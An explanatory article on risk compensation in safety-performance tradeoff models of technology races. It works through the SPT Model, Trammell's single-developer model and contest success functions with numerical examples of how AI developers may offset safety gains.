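# Risk compensation in safety-performance tradeoff models of technology races

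## What risk compensation is and how race models represent it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver who wears a seatbelt may drive a little faster. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety. It can also happen when companies or states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. If someone discovers how to make the technology safer, the competitors can keep the extra safety, or they can build a more capable and riskier version that improves their chance of winning. Researchers use formal models of such races, many of them written with artificial intelligence in mind, to work out how much of the extra safety remains after competitors make that choice.

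In 2022 Modeling Cooperation, a research group that studies competition in AI, announced the SPT Model, a web app for exploring a model of the safety-performance tradeoff by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. The group asked readers to imagine that researchers find a way to align many AI systems, though not all of them, which means making them act according to human values, with a fairly small loss of performance. The researchers share the method with every relevant company and government. The group then asked why, several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

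Part of Modeling Cooperation's explanation is that the breakthrough gave each company two new options. It could run a system of the old performance more safely, or run a more powerful system at a risk it would previously have refused. The pressure to outcompete rivals pushed it towards the second, even though nobody in the story hid the method or failed to understand it. The group thinks that with seatbelts and helmets, compensation usually reduces the safety benefit without eliminating it. It expects the effect to be worse for emerging technologies because of competition, but adds that compensation can be worrying even without rivals, especially where the harm falls on outsiders and no regulator steps in.

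### Moral hazard and crowding out

Two other mechanisms can make safety measures disappoint, and it is easy to run them together with risk compensation.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard. Risk compensation starts from a fall in the probability that a given action causes harm, whereas moral hazard starts from a shift of the harm to another party. A driver who speeds because the new brakes are better is compensating. Speeding because the insurer will pay for the damage is moral hazard, since insurance doesn't make a crash less likely. In race models, a disaster harms every competitor, whoever caused it. This harm to others helps explain why developers take too much risk in the first place. But it is present before a safety improvement as well as after it, so it cannot by itself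 explain why developers would take more risk once the technology is safer.

Crowding out happens when one group's safety work leads another group to do less of its own. Suppose university researchers publish a good method for testing AI systems, and a company responds by shrinking its own testing team. The company may ship the same system it would have shipped anyway, but with less testing than the new method and the full team would have provided together. If the company had kept its testers and shipped a more powerful system, that would have been risk compensation. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the risk falls by less than the researchers hoped.

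### Measuring the offset

Write R(C, A) for the disaster risk when a developer chooses performance C and the available safety technology is A. Performance here covers how capable, fast or widely deployed the system is. Safety technology improves from A₀ to A₁, and the developer responds by moving from C₀ to C₁. The change in risk then splits into two parts:

Change in risk = [R(C₀, A₁) − R(C₀, A₀)] + [R(C₁, A₁) − R(C₀, A₁)]

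The left bracket is the direct effect of better safety technology with performance held fixed. It is negative or, at worst, zero. The right bracket is the effect of the change in performance, and it is positive if the developer builds something more powerful. Stafford and colleagues describe the same two competing effects in their model. The offset share is the right bracket divided by the absolute value of the left one, and it measures the fraction of the safety gain that changed behaviour undoes.

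In a made-up example, each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a developer chooses 10 units, for a total risk of 20%. A discovery then halves the added risk to 1 point per unit, so the total would fall to 10% if the developer kept performance at 10 units.

- If the developer moves up to 14 units, the risk is 14%. Behaviour has undone 4 of the 10 points gained, so the offset share is 0.4 and compensation is partial.
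- At 20 units the risk is back at 20%. The offset share is 1, which is full compensation and the situation in the puzzle.
- At 23 units the risk is 23%, the offset share is 1.3, and the discovery has made disaster more likely.

The order of the two brackets is a convention, but it matters when the changes are large. If the performance change had come first in the partial case, it would have added 8 points of risk (from 20% to 28% under the old technology), and the discovery would then have removed 14. Holding performance fixed first is more natural because it starts from what people expect a safety measure to achieve. It also makes the direct effect a counterfactual, because once developers have responded, nobody can observe the risk the old system would have carried under the new technology.

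The discovery can still be valuable when the offset share is 1. In the second case, a single developer gets twice the performance at the old level of risk. In a race where the prize is simply being first, this benefit can disappear, because two rivals who both double their performance may have the same chances of winning as before.

### The parts of a race model

Each competitor, whether a company, research team or state, faces a choice between safety and performance. Stafford and colleagues give an example from the Cold War. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond quickly even if they lost contact with him. He knew that this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

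In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Its score in the race is its ability minus s. If it wins, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team with ability 1.5 can score anywhere from 0.5, with full precautions, to 1.5, with none. In this model, crowding out and risk compensation are the same act, because taking fewer precautions automatically increases performance.

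The safety-performance frontier is the highest performance attainable at each level of safety. It is a straight line for the team above, but curved in some other models. Modeling Cooperation compares it to an investor's tradeoff between risk and return. Better safety technology pushes the frontier outwards, so a developer can be safer at the same performance or perform better at the same level of safety. The frontier may also have a performance ceiling, beyond which more performance is unattainable or too costly however much risk a developer accepts.

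A contest success function turns the rivals' performance levels into chances of winning. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, a competitor's chance should rise with its own effort and fall with its opponent's, and the chances should add up to one. The two forms that matter here come from Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, who set the older ratio form (due to the economist Gordon Tullock) against a difference form of his own. For two rivals with performance C₁ and C₂, the first one's chance of winning is:

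Ratio form: C₁ʳ / (C₁ʳ + C₂ʳ)

Difference form: 1 / (1 + exp[−m(C₁ − C₂)])

The parameters r and m measure decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The table applies the two formulas to four pairs of rivals.

| Leader's performance against laggard's | Ratio form, r = 1 | Ratio form, r = 3 | Difference form, m = 1 | Difference form, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
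| 1 against 0 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 89% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 against 2 | 67% | 89% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 57% | 73% | 95% |

*Leader's chance of winning, calculated as an illustration.*

Under the ratio form, doubling both rivals' performance leaves their chances of winning unchanged, and a one-unit lead matters less as both rivals' performance rises. Under the difference form, a one-unit lead matters equally at every performance level. Between equal rivals at performance C, a small increase in one rival's performance raises its chance of winning at a rate of r/(4C) per unit in the ratio form and m/4 in the difference form. Once better safety technology has let both rivals raise their performance, their incentive to raise it further is weaker under the ratio form but unchanged under the difference form. The choice of form can therefore affect how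 much compensation a model produces.

The top row shows Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form. If one side commits nothing, the other wins everything by committing any amount, so the two sides can never settle on committing nothing. In the difference form they can, if the prize is small enough or the contest indecisive enough. He thought the ratio form suited clashes under close to ideal conditions, with full information and an open battlefield, and the difference form suited contests with refuges and poor information. The drawback of effort in his contests is the resources spent, while in a technology race it is mainly the added chance of disaster.

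When decisiveness is zero, chance alone determines the winner. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher performer's probability of winning approaches one. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, considered this a strong assumption and used the difference form instead, in a model of two states. They expect decisiveness to be low where developers must search widely for an idea that works, and high where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

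In both papers, the payoff is 1 for winning safely, 0 for everyone if there is a disaster, and 1 − η for losing to a rival who succeeds safely, where η is enmity. A competitor with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues use the same scale shifted down by 1, so the three payoffs are 0, −1 and −e, where e is enmity. They also add a payoff for a race that nobody finishes.

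An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Here is how it works, as an illustration on the payoffs of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two equally able states each take precautions of 0.9, so whoever wins will avoid disaster with probability 0.9. Enmity is 0.5 and decisiveness is 10. Each state's expected payoff is its own chance of winning times its own safety, plus the rival's chance times the rival's safety times 0.5:

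0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675

If one state cuts its precautions to 0.8, it gains 0.1 in performance, its chance of winning rises to 73%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.706. So 0.9 each was not an equilibrium. The rival has the same reason to cut, and both states keep cutting until they reach 0.4 each. Their chances of winning are then still even, but the risk of disaster has risen from 10% to 60%, and each state's expected payoff has fallen to 0.3. With a decisiveness of 1, the first cut would have raised the chance of winning to only 52.5% and lowered the expected payoff to 0.634, so neither state would have made it.

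Some models have more than one equilibrium, so the offset share depends on which one the competitors reach before and after the safety improvement. Modellers have to choose which equilibrium to assume, and Stafford and colleagues choose the one with the lowest risk of disaster.

### Three questions for every model

The example above has no term for safety technology, meaning a discovery that would make the same performance safer. Precautions of 0.9 give a survival probability of 0.9 by definition. Studying risk compensation requires adding such a term, and much of the disagreement between models comes from where they add it and how the rest of the model is set up. Three questions help identify these differences.

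1. What do the competitors choose? It may be performance alone, a level of precautions, separate budgets for safety and performance, or the moment of deployment. Competitors who can cut their own safety budgets may add crowding out to risk compensation. If they can wait, a safety improvement may bring deployment forward.

2. What does the safety improvement change? It may make every version of the technology safer, or only some versions. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer uses a modest system with a 5% risk and avoids a powerful one with a 20% risk. Work that takes the modest system down to 2% gives it no new reason to switch. If the work instead takes the powerful system down to 12% and the developer switches, the risk goes from 5% to 12%. The direct effect was zero in that case, because the developer was not using the powerful system, and the offset share has no finite value.

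3. What limits performance? If fear of disaster is the only thing holding a developer back, any reduction in danger loosens the restraint. A developer already at the performance ceiling has nothing left to add, and a safety improvement that leaves the ceiling where it was lowers the risk by its full direct effect.

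## A single developer with no rival

Risk compensation does not require competition. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) examined how a single developer with no rivals would respond to better safety technology. He found that the developer could undo the entire safety gain, or even leave risk higher than before, while acting rationally and knowing exactly how dangerous its system was.

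One case Trammell had in mind was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI system's answers and training steers the system towards the answers they prefer. This makes AI more reliable, but he suggested that it may also be making some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

### How the developer chooses

People outside the developer first do safety research, which sets the level of safety technology, A. The developer then chooses its performance, C. It does no safety research of its own, so the outside research cannot crowd any out.

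If the developer chose its performance before outsiders added safety research, every addition would make survival more likely. Trammell thinks people often assume this order when they judge the value of safety research. The assumption is partly right, because developers take time to respond to other people's work, but they do eventually respond.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. If there is no catastrophe it gets C + v, where v is the value of going without the technology. A positive v means that life without the technology is better than the catastrophe. The survival probability is e^(−C/A), which equals 1 at zero performance and falls as performance rises, more slowly when A is high. Expected utility is the product of the two:

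e^(−C/A) × (C + v)

One unit of performance is defined as any improvement that adds one unit to the developer's utility, so the linear form C + v loses no generality unless performance reaches a ceiling. Zero performance is the highest level that carries no risk of catastrophe. Trammell made this explicit after a reader pointed out that some useful AI poses no such risk, so v already includes the value of those uses.

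Raising performance slightly increases the developer's utility after survival by a proportion 1/(C + v) per unit. It also reduces the survival probability by a proportion 1/A per unit. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which gives its best choice and the survival probability that follows:

C = A − v

Survival probability = e^(−(A − v)/A) = e^(−(1 − v/A))

If v is positive and A is no higher than v, the formula for C gives zero or less. The developer then stays at zero performance and survival is certain.

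| Safety technology A | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C = 3, survival 0.22 | C = 2, survival 0.37 | C = 1, survival 0.61 |
| 4 | C = 5, survival 0.29 | C = 4, survival 0.37 | C = 3, survival 0.47 |
| 10 | C = 11, survival 0.33 | C = 10, survival 0.37 | C = 9, survival 0.41 |

*Calculated from Trammell's formulas as an illustration.*

When v = 0, the developer considers life without the technology as bad as the catastrophe. It doubles performance whenever A doubles, and the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or about 0.37. When v is negative, the developer considers life without the technology worse than the catastrophe, and better safety technology makes survival more likely. When v is positive, which Trammell considers more plausible, better safety technology makes survival less likely. As A goes from 2 to 4, the offset share is about 0.75 for v = −1, exactly 1 for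 v = 0 and about 1.8 for v = 1.

When safety technology, A, doubles, the proportional loss from extra performance halves, so the developer raises performance, C, until C + v has doubled. At A = 2 and v = 1, C + v is 2, so performance is 1. If A rises to 4 and v stays at 1, C + v rises to 4 and performance rises to 3. The system becomes more dangerous because performance has tripled while safety technology has only doubled.

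A developer with a high v is still the safer one at every level of A in the table. It has more to lose, so it starts out cautious, and better safety technology makes it less cautious. By its own standards, it is better off despite the extra danger. For v = 1, its expected utility rises from 1 with no risky system to 1.2, 1.9 and 4.1 at the three levels of A.

### Why better safety makes performance cheaper

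Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. A government wants people to eat more carrots, so it funds an improvement that lets farmers grow 1.2 carrots where they used to grow one, which makes carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but her demand for potatoes could rise or fall. She will switch from potatoes to carrots if she only wants calories, but if she likes a certain ratio of the two in her stew, she will spend some of the savings on potatoes.

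An intermediate case is a shopper whose satisfaction equals the number of carrots she buys times the number of potatoes. She always spends half her budget on each, so if carrots get cheaper, she buys more carrots and the same number of potatoes.

Performance corresponds to carrots here, and survival to potatoes. When A doubles, the developer can double its performance at the same survival probability. This is equivalent to a fall in the price of carrots, even though the research that raises A is called safety research. If v = 0, the developer's expected utility is survival probability times performance, like the last shopper's, so it chooses the same survival probability as before. If v is positive, utility has an added term because survival has some value even without performance. The two goods are then closer substitutes, so an increase in A leads the developer to choose a lower survival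 probability.

The argument depends on the shape of the survival function. Write P(C, A) for the survival probability. For any improvement from A to A′ there has to be one number m, the same at every performance level, by which the developer can multiply performance without changing the risk:

P(C, A) = P(mC, A′) for every C

For e^(−C/A), m is A′/A. The function 1 − C²/A also satisfies the condition, with m equal to the square root of A′/A, and a developer with v = 0 then keeps the probability of survival at two-thirds whatever the safety technology. Trammell says that his results also hold for A/(C + A), but they hold only in an extreme form. Whenever A exceeds v, the developer's expected utility keeps rising with performance, so no level of performance is best unless performance has a ceiling.

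Some safety improvements don't work like a price cut. Imagine, as an illustration, a flaw that adds the same hazard to every risky version of a system, whether modest or powerful. Fixing it improves the odds of every version by the same proportion. A developer that already runs one of them then has no reason to change its performance, and the offset share is zero. (A developer that was running none might start.)

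Trammell's assumptions exclude this case, because in his model survival is certain at zero performance whatever the safety technology. A safety improvement therefore raises the chance of survival at every level of performance except zero. Its benefit must grow with performance over at least some range, where it acts like a subsidy to performance.

He therefore advises safety researchers, other things being equal, to try to make the medium-performance system that a developer was going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for a powerful system that it was holding back out of fear. But he adds that if many people already work on systems close to deployment, research on the powerful ones is less likely to crowd out somebody else's.

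### Adding a performance ceiling

The model so far assumes that the developer would always gain from higher performance if safety were not a concern. Trammell calls this a strong assumption because, at any given time, higher performance costs more, and eventually it would not be worth the money even if it were perfectly safe. He therefore adds a ceiling on performance. The table uses v = 1 and a ceiling of 3.

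| Safety technology A | Survival without a ceiling | Performance with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

*Calculated as an illustration.*

Up to A = 4 the ceiling has no effect, and survival falls as before. Beyond that point performance stays at 3, so every improvement in safety technology raises survival. The relation between safety technology and survival is therefore U-shaped, which Trammell expects to be typical when v is positive and performance has a limit.

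The size of an improvement then matters as well as its direction. A step from A = 2 to A = 4 has an offset share of 1.8, but a single step from A = 2 to A = 10 has an offset share of only 0.55, because it takes the developer past the bottom of the U and partway up the other side.

Trammell finds the sharp corner at A = 4 suspicious. He writes that making planes 1% safer would probably lead people to fly a little more, though not 1% more. In a smoother version of the model, gaining the last bit of utility below the ceiling would require a very large increase in capability, and so a large increase in danger. A developer would always stop slightly short of the ceiling, and some compensation would remain at every level of safety.

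He uses aircraft to illustrate the whole U. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Passengers would gain little from reckless flying except a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video, so aviation is close to its ceiling.

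The example is looser than the model because it switches from the total number of crashes to the chance of a crash per flight. Wider use counts as higher performance, so a lower risk per flight means a lower total risk only if the number of flights did not grow faster than the risk per flight fell.

Trammell uses heroin as an example of a product far below its ceiling. People use it much less than alcohol, although it is apparently more enjoyable, presumably because it is so much more dangerous. He judges that it currently causes fewer deaths than alcohol. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now and eventually kill more people than alcohol does. Heroin deaths would then have risen despite the safety improvement, so the offset share would be above 1. This is a thought experiment, and Trammell concedes that people also avoid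 heroin because it is illegal and socially discouraged, though he attributes much of the illegality and disapproval to its danger.

He suspects that distance from the ceiling also explains why studies have found more compensation in stock-car racing than in ordinary driving. Racing drivers can greatly improve their chances of winning by going slightly faster, so they give up a lot of useful speed for fear of crashing.

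Trammell expects compensation to be more than full when life without the technology is better than the catastrophe and fear is keeping performance far below the ceiling. He thinks it is usually only partial, because one of these conditions often fails, most likely the second. Developers also take time to respond, and survival is more likely until they do. This delay makes compensation hard to detect, so a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about its long-run effect.

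### The dangerous valley

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) had described a similar U in words in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, which advises governments and foundations that fund alignment research. By alignment they mean alignment with the developer's intentions. If alignment is very low, even a selfish developer won't deploy the system, because a catastrophe would harm the developer more than deployment could benefit it. If alignment is very high, the developer deploys the system and a large accident is unlikely. They call the range in between the dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society.

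The valley arises because the developer does not bear all the losses from a catastrophe. In Trammell's model, survival can fall without any such difference of interests, so the two accounts measure different things. To combine them, suppose society gains as much from performance as the developer does but values going without the technology at 3, while the developer values it at 1, and there is no ceiling. When the developer chooses for itself, society's expected utility is 2.4 at A = 2, 2.8 at A = 4 and 4.9 at A = 10, compared with 3 without the technology. From A = 1 to about A = 4.5, the developer would deploy the technology even though society would be better off without it. Beyond 4.5, survival keeps falling, but society gains on balance because it values the extra performance more than the lost safety.

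A developer can also enter the valley by misjudging the risk. Guest and colleagues point out that anyone with influence over deployment, including regulators, faces the same problem, and that it can arise earlier, at the decision to start or continue training a model. They recommend licences that let a regulator block a deployment, and a "Windfall Clause" under which developers would redistribute profits above a very high threshold. They also want to limit the number of organisations able to deploy dangerous systems by controlling access to large computing clusters and protecting models from theft. They expect alignment research to be highly beneficial with such safeguards in place, and don't conclude that funders should stop supporting it.

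A related argument concerns the size of the disaster rather than its probability. *AI Safety* (2024) compares safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber keep her grip. If she is going to fall eventually, the chalk means she falls from higher up. Similarly, a measure that delays an AI system's first failure may let the system become more powerful before it fails. This can happen without anyone choosing a riskier system, so it isn't risk compensation in the usual sense. The argument depends on the assumptions that a failure will happen anyway and that a later one will be worse. In Trammell's model, by contrast, every catastrophe is equally bad.

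### Are developers holding back, and do they see the same danger?

A reader who commented on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that the condition about the ceiling holds for AI. The reader said compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers give up a lot of performance because they are worried about safety. The reader didn't think this was happening in 2024 and thought it might never happen. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety research, so the research simply lowers the risk.

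The reader accepted that developers could show restraint later, and that earlier safety research could then weaken it. But in that case the main danger might come from the one developer that underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are, so it could be useful in the situation where compensation is strongest.

Trammell replied that he was only showing how to think about compensation, not claiming that it is large for AI. He agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance that this would change. If developers can eventually build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, fear is more likely to keep them far below the ceiling, and compensation would then be strong. He added that if most safety research works by informing people about risk, he was glad to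 hear it. The reader's objection limits when the model applies but does not challenge its logic, and the model does not establish whether AI developers are holding back.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the model describes the real disagreement between developers and their critics. He doubted that he could distinguish a developer's preferences over safety and performance from an outside safety researcher's, since many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from safe AI and should be willing to accept some risk to get them. He thought the two groups disagreed mainly about how dangerous the systems were.

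Trammell thought preferences did differ somewhat, for example between someone who wants great results for people alive today and someone who cares most about the distant future. He agreed that beliefs could well matter more, but argued that the logic of compensation still holds when people disagree about the overall level of danger. A developer that always believes A to be twice its true value chooses C = 2A − v. For v = 1, the true survival probability is then 0.22 at A = 2 and 0.17 at A = 4. Survival is much less likely than with a well-informed developer, but its probability still falls as the technology improves.

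Shah's point changes which remedy looks best. At A = 4, correcting this developer's belief would raise the probability of survival from 0.17 to 0.47 without changing the developer's preferences or adding new safety technology. Trammell recommends informing developers about risks they underestimate, for instance by testing their models for dangerous abilities, as an alternative to safety research that they might offset.

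Trammell agrees that the amount of compensation does change when a developer misjudges how much each improvement helps. Suppose v is 0 and A rises from 4 to 16. A well-informed developer would quadruple its performance, leaving survival at 0.37. A developer that sees only a twofold improvement raises performance from 2 to 4, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. One that sees an eightfold improvement raises performance from 8 to 64, and survival falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Safety research therefore does the most good where developers underrate it, but Trammell doubts that anyone could exploit this by keeping a discovery secret, since a developer has to know about a safety method to use it.

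## Two rivals choosing a point on a safety-performance frontier

A developer with a rival has an additional reason to turn better safety technology into performance, because the rival may do so and win if the developer holds back. Trager and his co-authors built the SPT Model to study this situation. They described it in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, but do not seem to have released the paper. The public sources are the model's web app, a short introduction to the app from the AI governance research centre GovAI, titled *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains the main results with graphs rather than equations.

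### What the SPT Model shows

Performance can come from investment, such as buying more computing power, or from a decision about how to use an existing technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of a carmaker deciding whether its self-driving mode should work only on highways or also on city streets. They expect that increasing performance in this second way makes the same level of safety more costly. Choosing a point on the safety-performance frontier is a decision of this kind.

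Modeling Cooperation's graph of a breakthrough shows competing companies moving along the new frontier towards more performance and less safety. They may continue until the whole safety gain is gone.

Companies at the performance ceiling, which the group calls the performance boundary, can't raise performance any further, so a safety improvement there always reduces risk. The app has a setting for how steeply safety falls as performance rises, and better safety technology makes this slope less steep. In the group's example, total safety hardly changes as the slope starts to flatten, and begins to rise only once companies have reached the ceiling.

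Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies are probably already at the ceiling. If companies are somewhat careful and far below the ceiling, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are guaranteed to increase safety. The group concedes that the model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery might also help researchers develop more capable technology, which would move the ceiling. It expects some compensation in that case, though probably less than among companies far below the ceiling.

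### A race with a ratio contest

The race below is an illustration. Its results are calculations from stated assumptions, and the SPT Model may differ in its details.

Two equally able rivals each choose a performance level C. The winner deploys its system, which avoids disaster with probability e^(−C/A), the same survival function that Trammell used for a developer with no rival. The payoffs are again those of Emery-Xu and colleagues: 1 for a safe win, 1 − η for a safe loss and 0 for a disaster. If p is the first rival's chance of winning, its expected payoff is:

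p × e^(−C₁/A) + (1 − p) × (1 − η) × e^(−C₂/A)

Suppose the contest has the ratio form with decisiveness r, and both rivals have performance C. One considers raising its performance slightly.

- Its chance of winning rises by r/(4C) per unit. Each extra chance of winning replaces a safe loss with a safe win, which is worth η as long as there is no disaster. The gain is therefore η × r/(4C), times the survival probability.
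- Its own system wins half the time, and the survival probability of that system falls by a proportion 1/A per unit. The loss is ½ × 1/A, times the survival probability.

The survival probability appears on both sides and cancels. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

C = ηrA/2

Survival probability = e^(−C/A) = e^(−ηr/2)

Safety technology, A, does not appear in the second formula. When A doubles, both rivals double their performance, and the chance of disaster stays the same. Compensation is full at every level of decisiveness and every level of enmity above zero, though both affect how high the risk is.

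When η = 1, r = 1 and A = 2, each rival chooses performance C = 1 and survival is 0.61. A discovery that raises A to 4 would lift survival to 0.78 if both rivals kept C at 1. Instead, both raise C to 2, and survival stays at 0.61.

The rivals don't gain from the discovery either. Performance has no value here except for winning, so each rival's expected payoff is 0.30 both before and after the discovery.

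A condition on small changes could in principle pick out a bad choice, or a choice that a large change would beat, so it needs checking. Let one rival choose x while the other stays at y. Adding performance pays as long as:

(r/x) × yʳ/(xʳ + yʳ) × [1 − (1 − η) × e^((x − y)/A)] > 1/A

Every factor on the left falls as x rises. Once the square bracket reaches zero, more performance only lowers the payoff. The payoff therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, and the formula for C gives that peak. With A = 2 and the rival at 1, the payoff is 0.26 at x = 0.5, 0.30 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = 2. The rivals cannot have unequal performance in equilibrium, because the one behind would always have the stronger reason to add more.

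Whether the loser can also cause a disaster makes little difference to the offset share. Jensen and colleagues consider both possibilities in their model. If both rivals deploy in the model here, and a disaster from either one ruins both, they still choose C = A/2 when η and r are 1. The probability of survival is then 0.37, because two dangerous systems are running, and it again doesn't depend on A.

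### Adding the ceiling

If performance cannot exceed 2, the rivals behave as before up to A = 4. Beyond that, they would choose performance above 2 but can't, so further improvements in safety technology reduce the risk. The probability of survival is still 0.61 at A = 4 and reaches 0.78 at A = 8. Modeling Cooperation's graph has the same pattern, flat at first and then rising.

The improvement in safety technology needed to change survival depends on where the rivals start. Safety technology must more than double from A = 2, and improve more than eightfold from A = 0.5. A step from 2 to 8 has an offset share of about 0.4, since the rivals use part of the gain to reach the ceiling and the rest raises survival.

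The illustration also helps explain the claim that safety research has the most effect when companies are not safety-conscious. Suppose two reckless rivals ignore the danger and always build at the ceiling. The discovery raises their survival probability by 24 percentage points, from 0.37 at A = 2 to 0.61 at A = 4, while the careful pair's stays at 0.61. The reckless pair is not safer than the careful pair at any level of safety technology, so the claim gives no reason to want companies to care less about safety.

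If the discovery also raises the ceiling, some of the gain disappears. Suppose A rises from 4 to 8 and the ceiling from 2 to 2.5. Both rivals move up to 2.5, and survival is 0.73 instead of the 0.78 it would be with the ceiling still at 2. The offset share is a little under 0.3, which fits Modeling Cooperation's guess that compensation would be milder in this case.

### The difference form

The next variant changes only the contest, replacing the ratio form with the difference form. It uses decisiveness m = 2, η = 1 and the same ceiling of 2.

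With equal rivals, one more unit of performance now raises the chance of winning by m/4, or 0.5, at any level. The gain is 0.5 and the loss is ½ × 1/A, each multiplied by the survival probability. Neither depends on C. Both rivals stay at zero performance if A is below 1, because the loss is then larger at every level, and go to the ceiling if A is above 1, because the gain is larger.

| Safety technology A | Ratio form: performance | Ratio form: survival | Difference form: performance | Difference form: survival |
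|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.78 |

*Calculated as an illustration, with η = 1, r = 1, m = 2 and a ceiling of 2.*

As A passes 1, the risk of disaster jumps from 0 to about 86%. After that, the risk falls with every improvement because the rivals are at the ceiling, but it falls slowly, and A has to reach about 19 before the risk is back below 10%. The offset share of the jump has no finite value because the direct effect was zero.

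With the difference form, m replaces r/x on the left side of the earlier condition. That side still falls as x rises, so each rival's payoff again has a single peak and these are equilibria in the full sense. The outcome is ambiguous only when A is exactly 1, because then every pair of equal performance levels is an equilibrium.

The discovery leaves both rivals worse off. Each had an expected payoff of 0.5 while both stayed at zero performance. Just above A = 1, that payoff is about 0.07, and it never returns to 0.5, however safe the technology becomes. Neither rival can avoid this loss by holding back alone. At A = 1.1, a rival that returned to zero performance while the other stayed at 2 would have a 2% chance of winning, and its expected payoff would drop from 0.08 to 0.02.

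The leap is sudden because, with the survival function e^(−C/A), each extra unit of performance reduces survival by the same proportion, so the rivals have no reason to stop between zero and the ceiling. If survival is instead e^(−(C/A)²), each extra unit is more dangerous than the last, and the rivals choose C = A²/2 until they reach the ceiling at A = 2. Survival falls from 0.78 at A = 1 to 0.57 at A = 1.5 and 0.37 at A = 2, then rises back to 0.78 at A = 4. The change is now gradual, but better safety technology still makes disaster more likely over a wide range. In a ratio contest, the same survival function again gives full compensation, with survival constant at 0.78 below the ceiling when η and r are 1.

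Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that total risk can rise in the SPT Model but considers this result highly unlikely to apply in practice. It says the rise requires a safety improvement that scales to all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins the competition, and it considers both assumptions quite restrictive.

The announcement does not specify the formula. If it is the difference form, that assumption looks less restrictive than the group suggests. Emery-Xu and Trager, who both worked on the SPT Model, chose the difference form with Park for their own model of technology races because the size of the gap between rivals appears to matter in such races. The other assumption seems the better reason for doubt, because it requires a safety discovery to make each unit of performance less dangerous, even at levels no existing system has reached.

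Safety progress can also weaken the incentive to race if its effects are modelled differently. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), faster safety progress favours pacing over racing, though both firms racing remains an equilibrium.

### Which discoveries change behaviour

Every improvement so far has raised A, which makes each unit of performance less dangerous. Other discoveries work differently, and the condition for equilibrium shows which ones rivals will compensate for. For two equal rivals and any survival function, it is:

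Proportional loss of survival from one more unit of performance = 2η × gain in the chance of winning from one more unit

The right side is ηr/(2C) in the ratio form and ηm/2 in the difference form. Safety technology can enter only on the left. The overall level of danger doesn't appear in the condition because it cancelled when the gain was set against the loss. A rival with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and a rival with a 50% chance face the same decision if one more unit of performance would reduce each rival's chance by a twentieth of its current value.

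So a discovery leads rivals to build something more powerful if it reduces the proportional loss at their current performance. If it leaves the proportional loss unchanged, small changes in performance benefit them no more than before. If it increases the proportional loss, they have a reason to build something less powerful.

To compare four discoveries from the same starting point, suppose the technology has a flaw that adds a 20% chance of disaster to every version. Survival is then 0.8 × e^(−C/2), which falls at a proportional rate of 0.5 per unit of performance. In a ratio contest with η = r = 1 and a ceiling of 2, the rivals choose C = 1, and survival is 0.49.

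| Discovery | Proportional loss at C = 1 | New performance | Survival if performance stayed at 1 | Survival after the response | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
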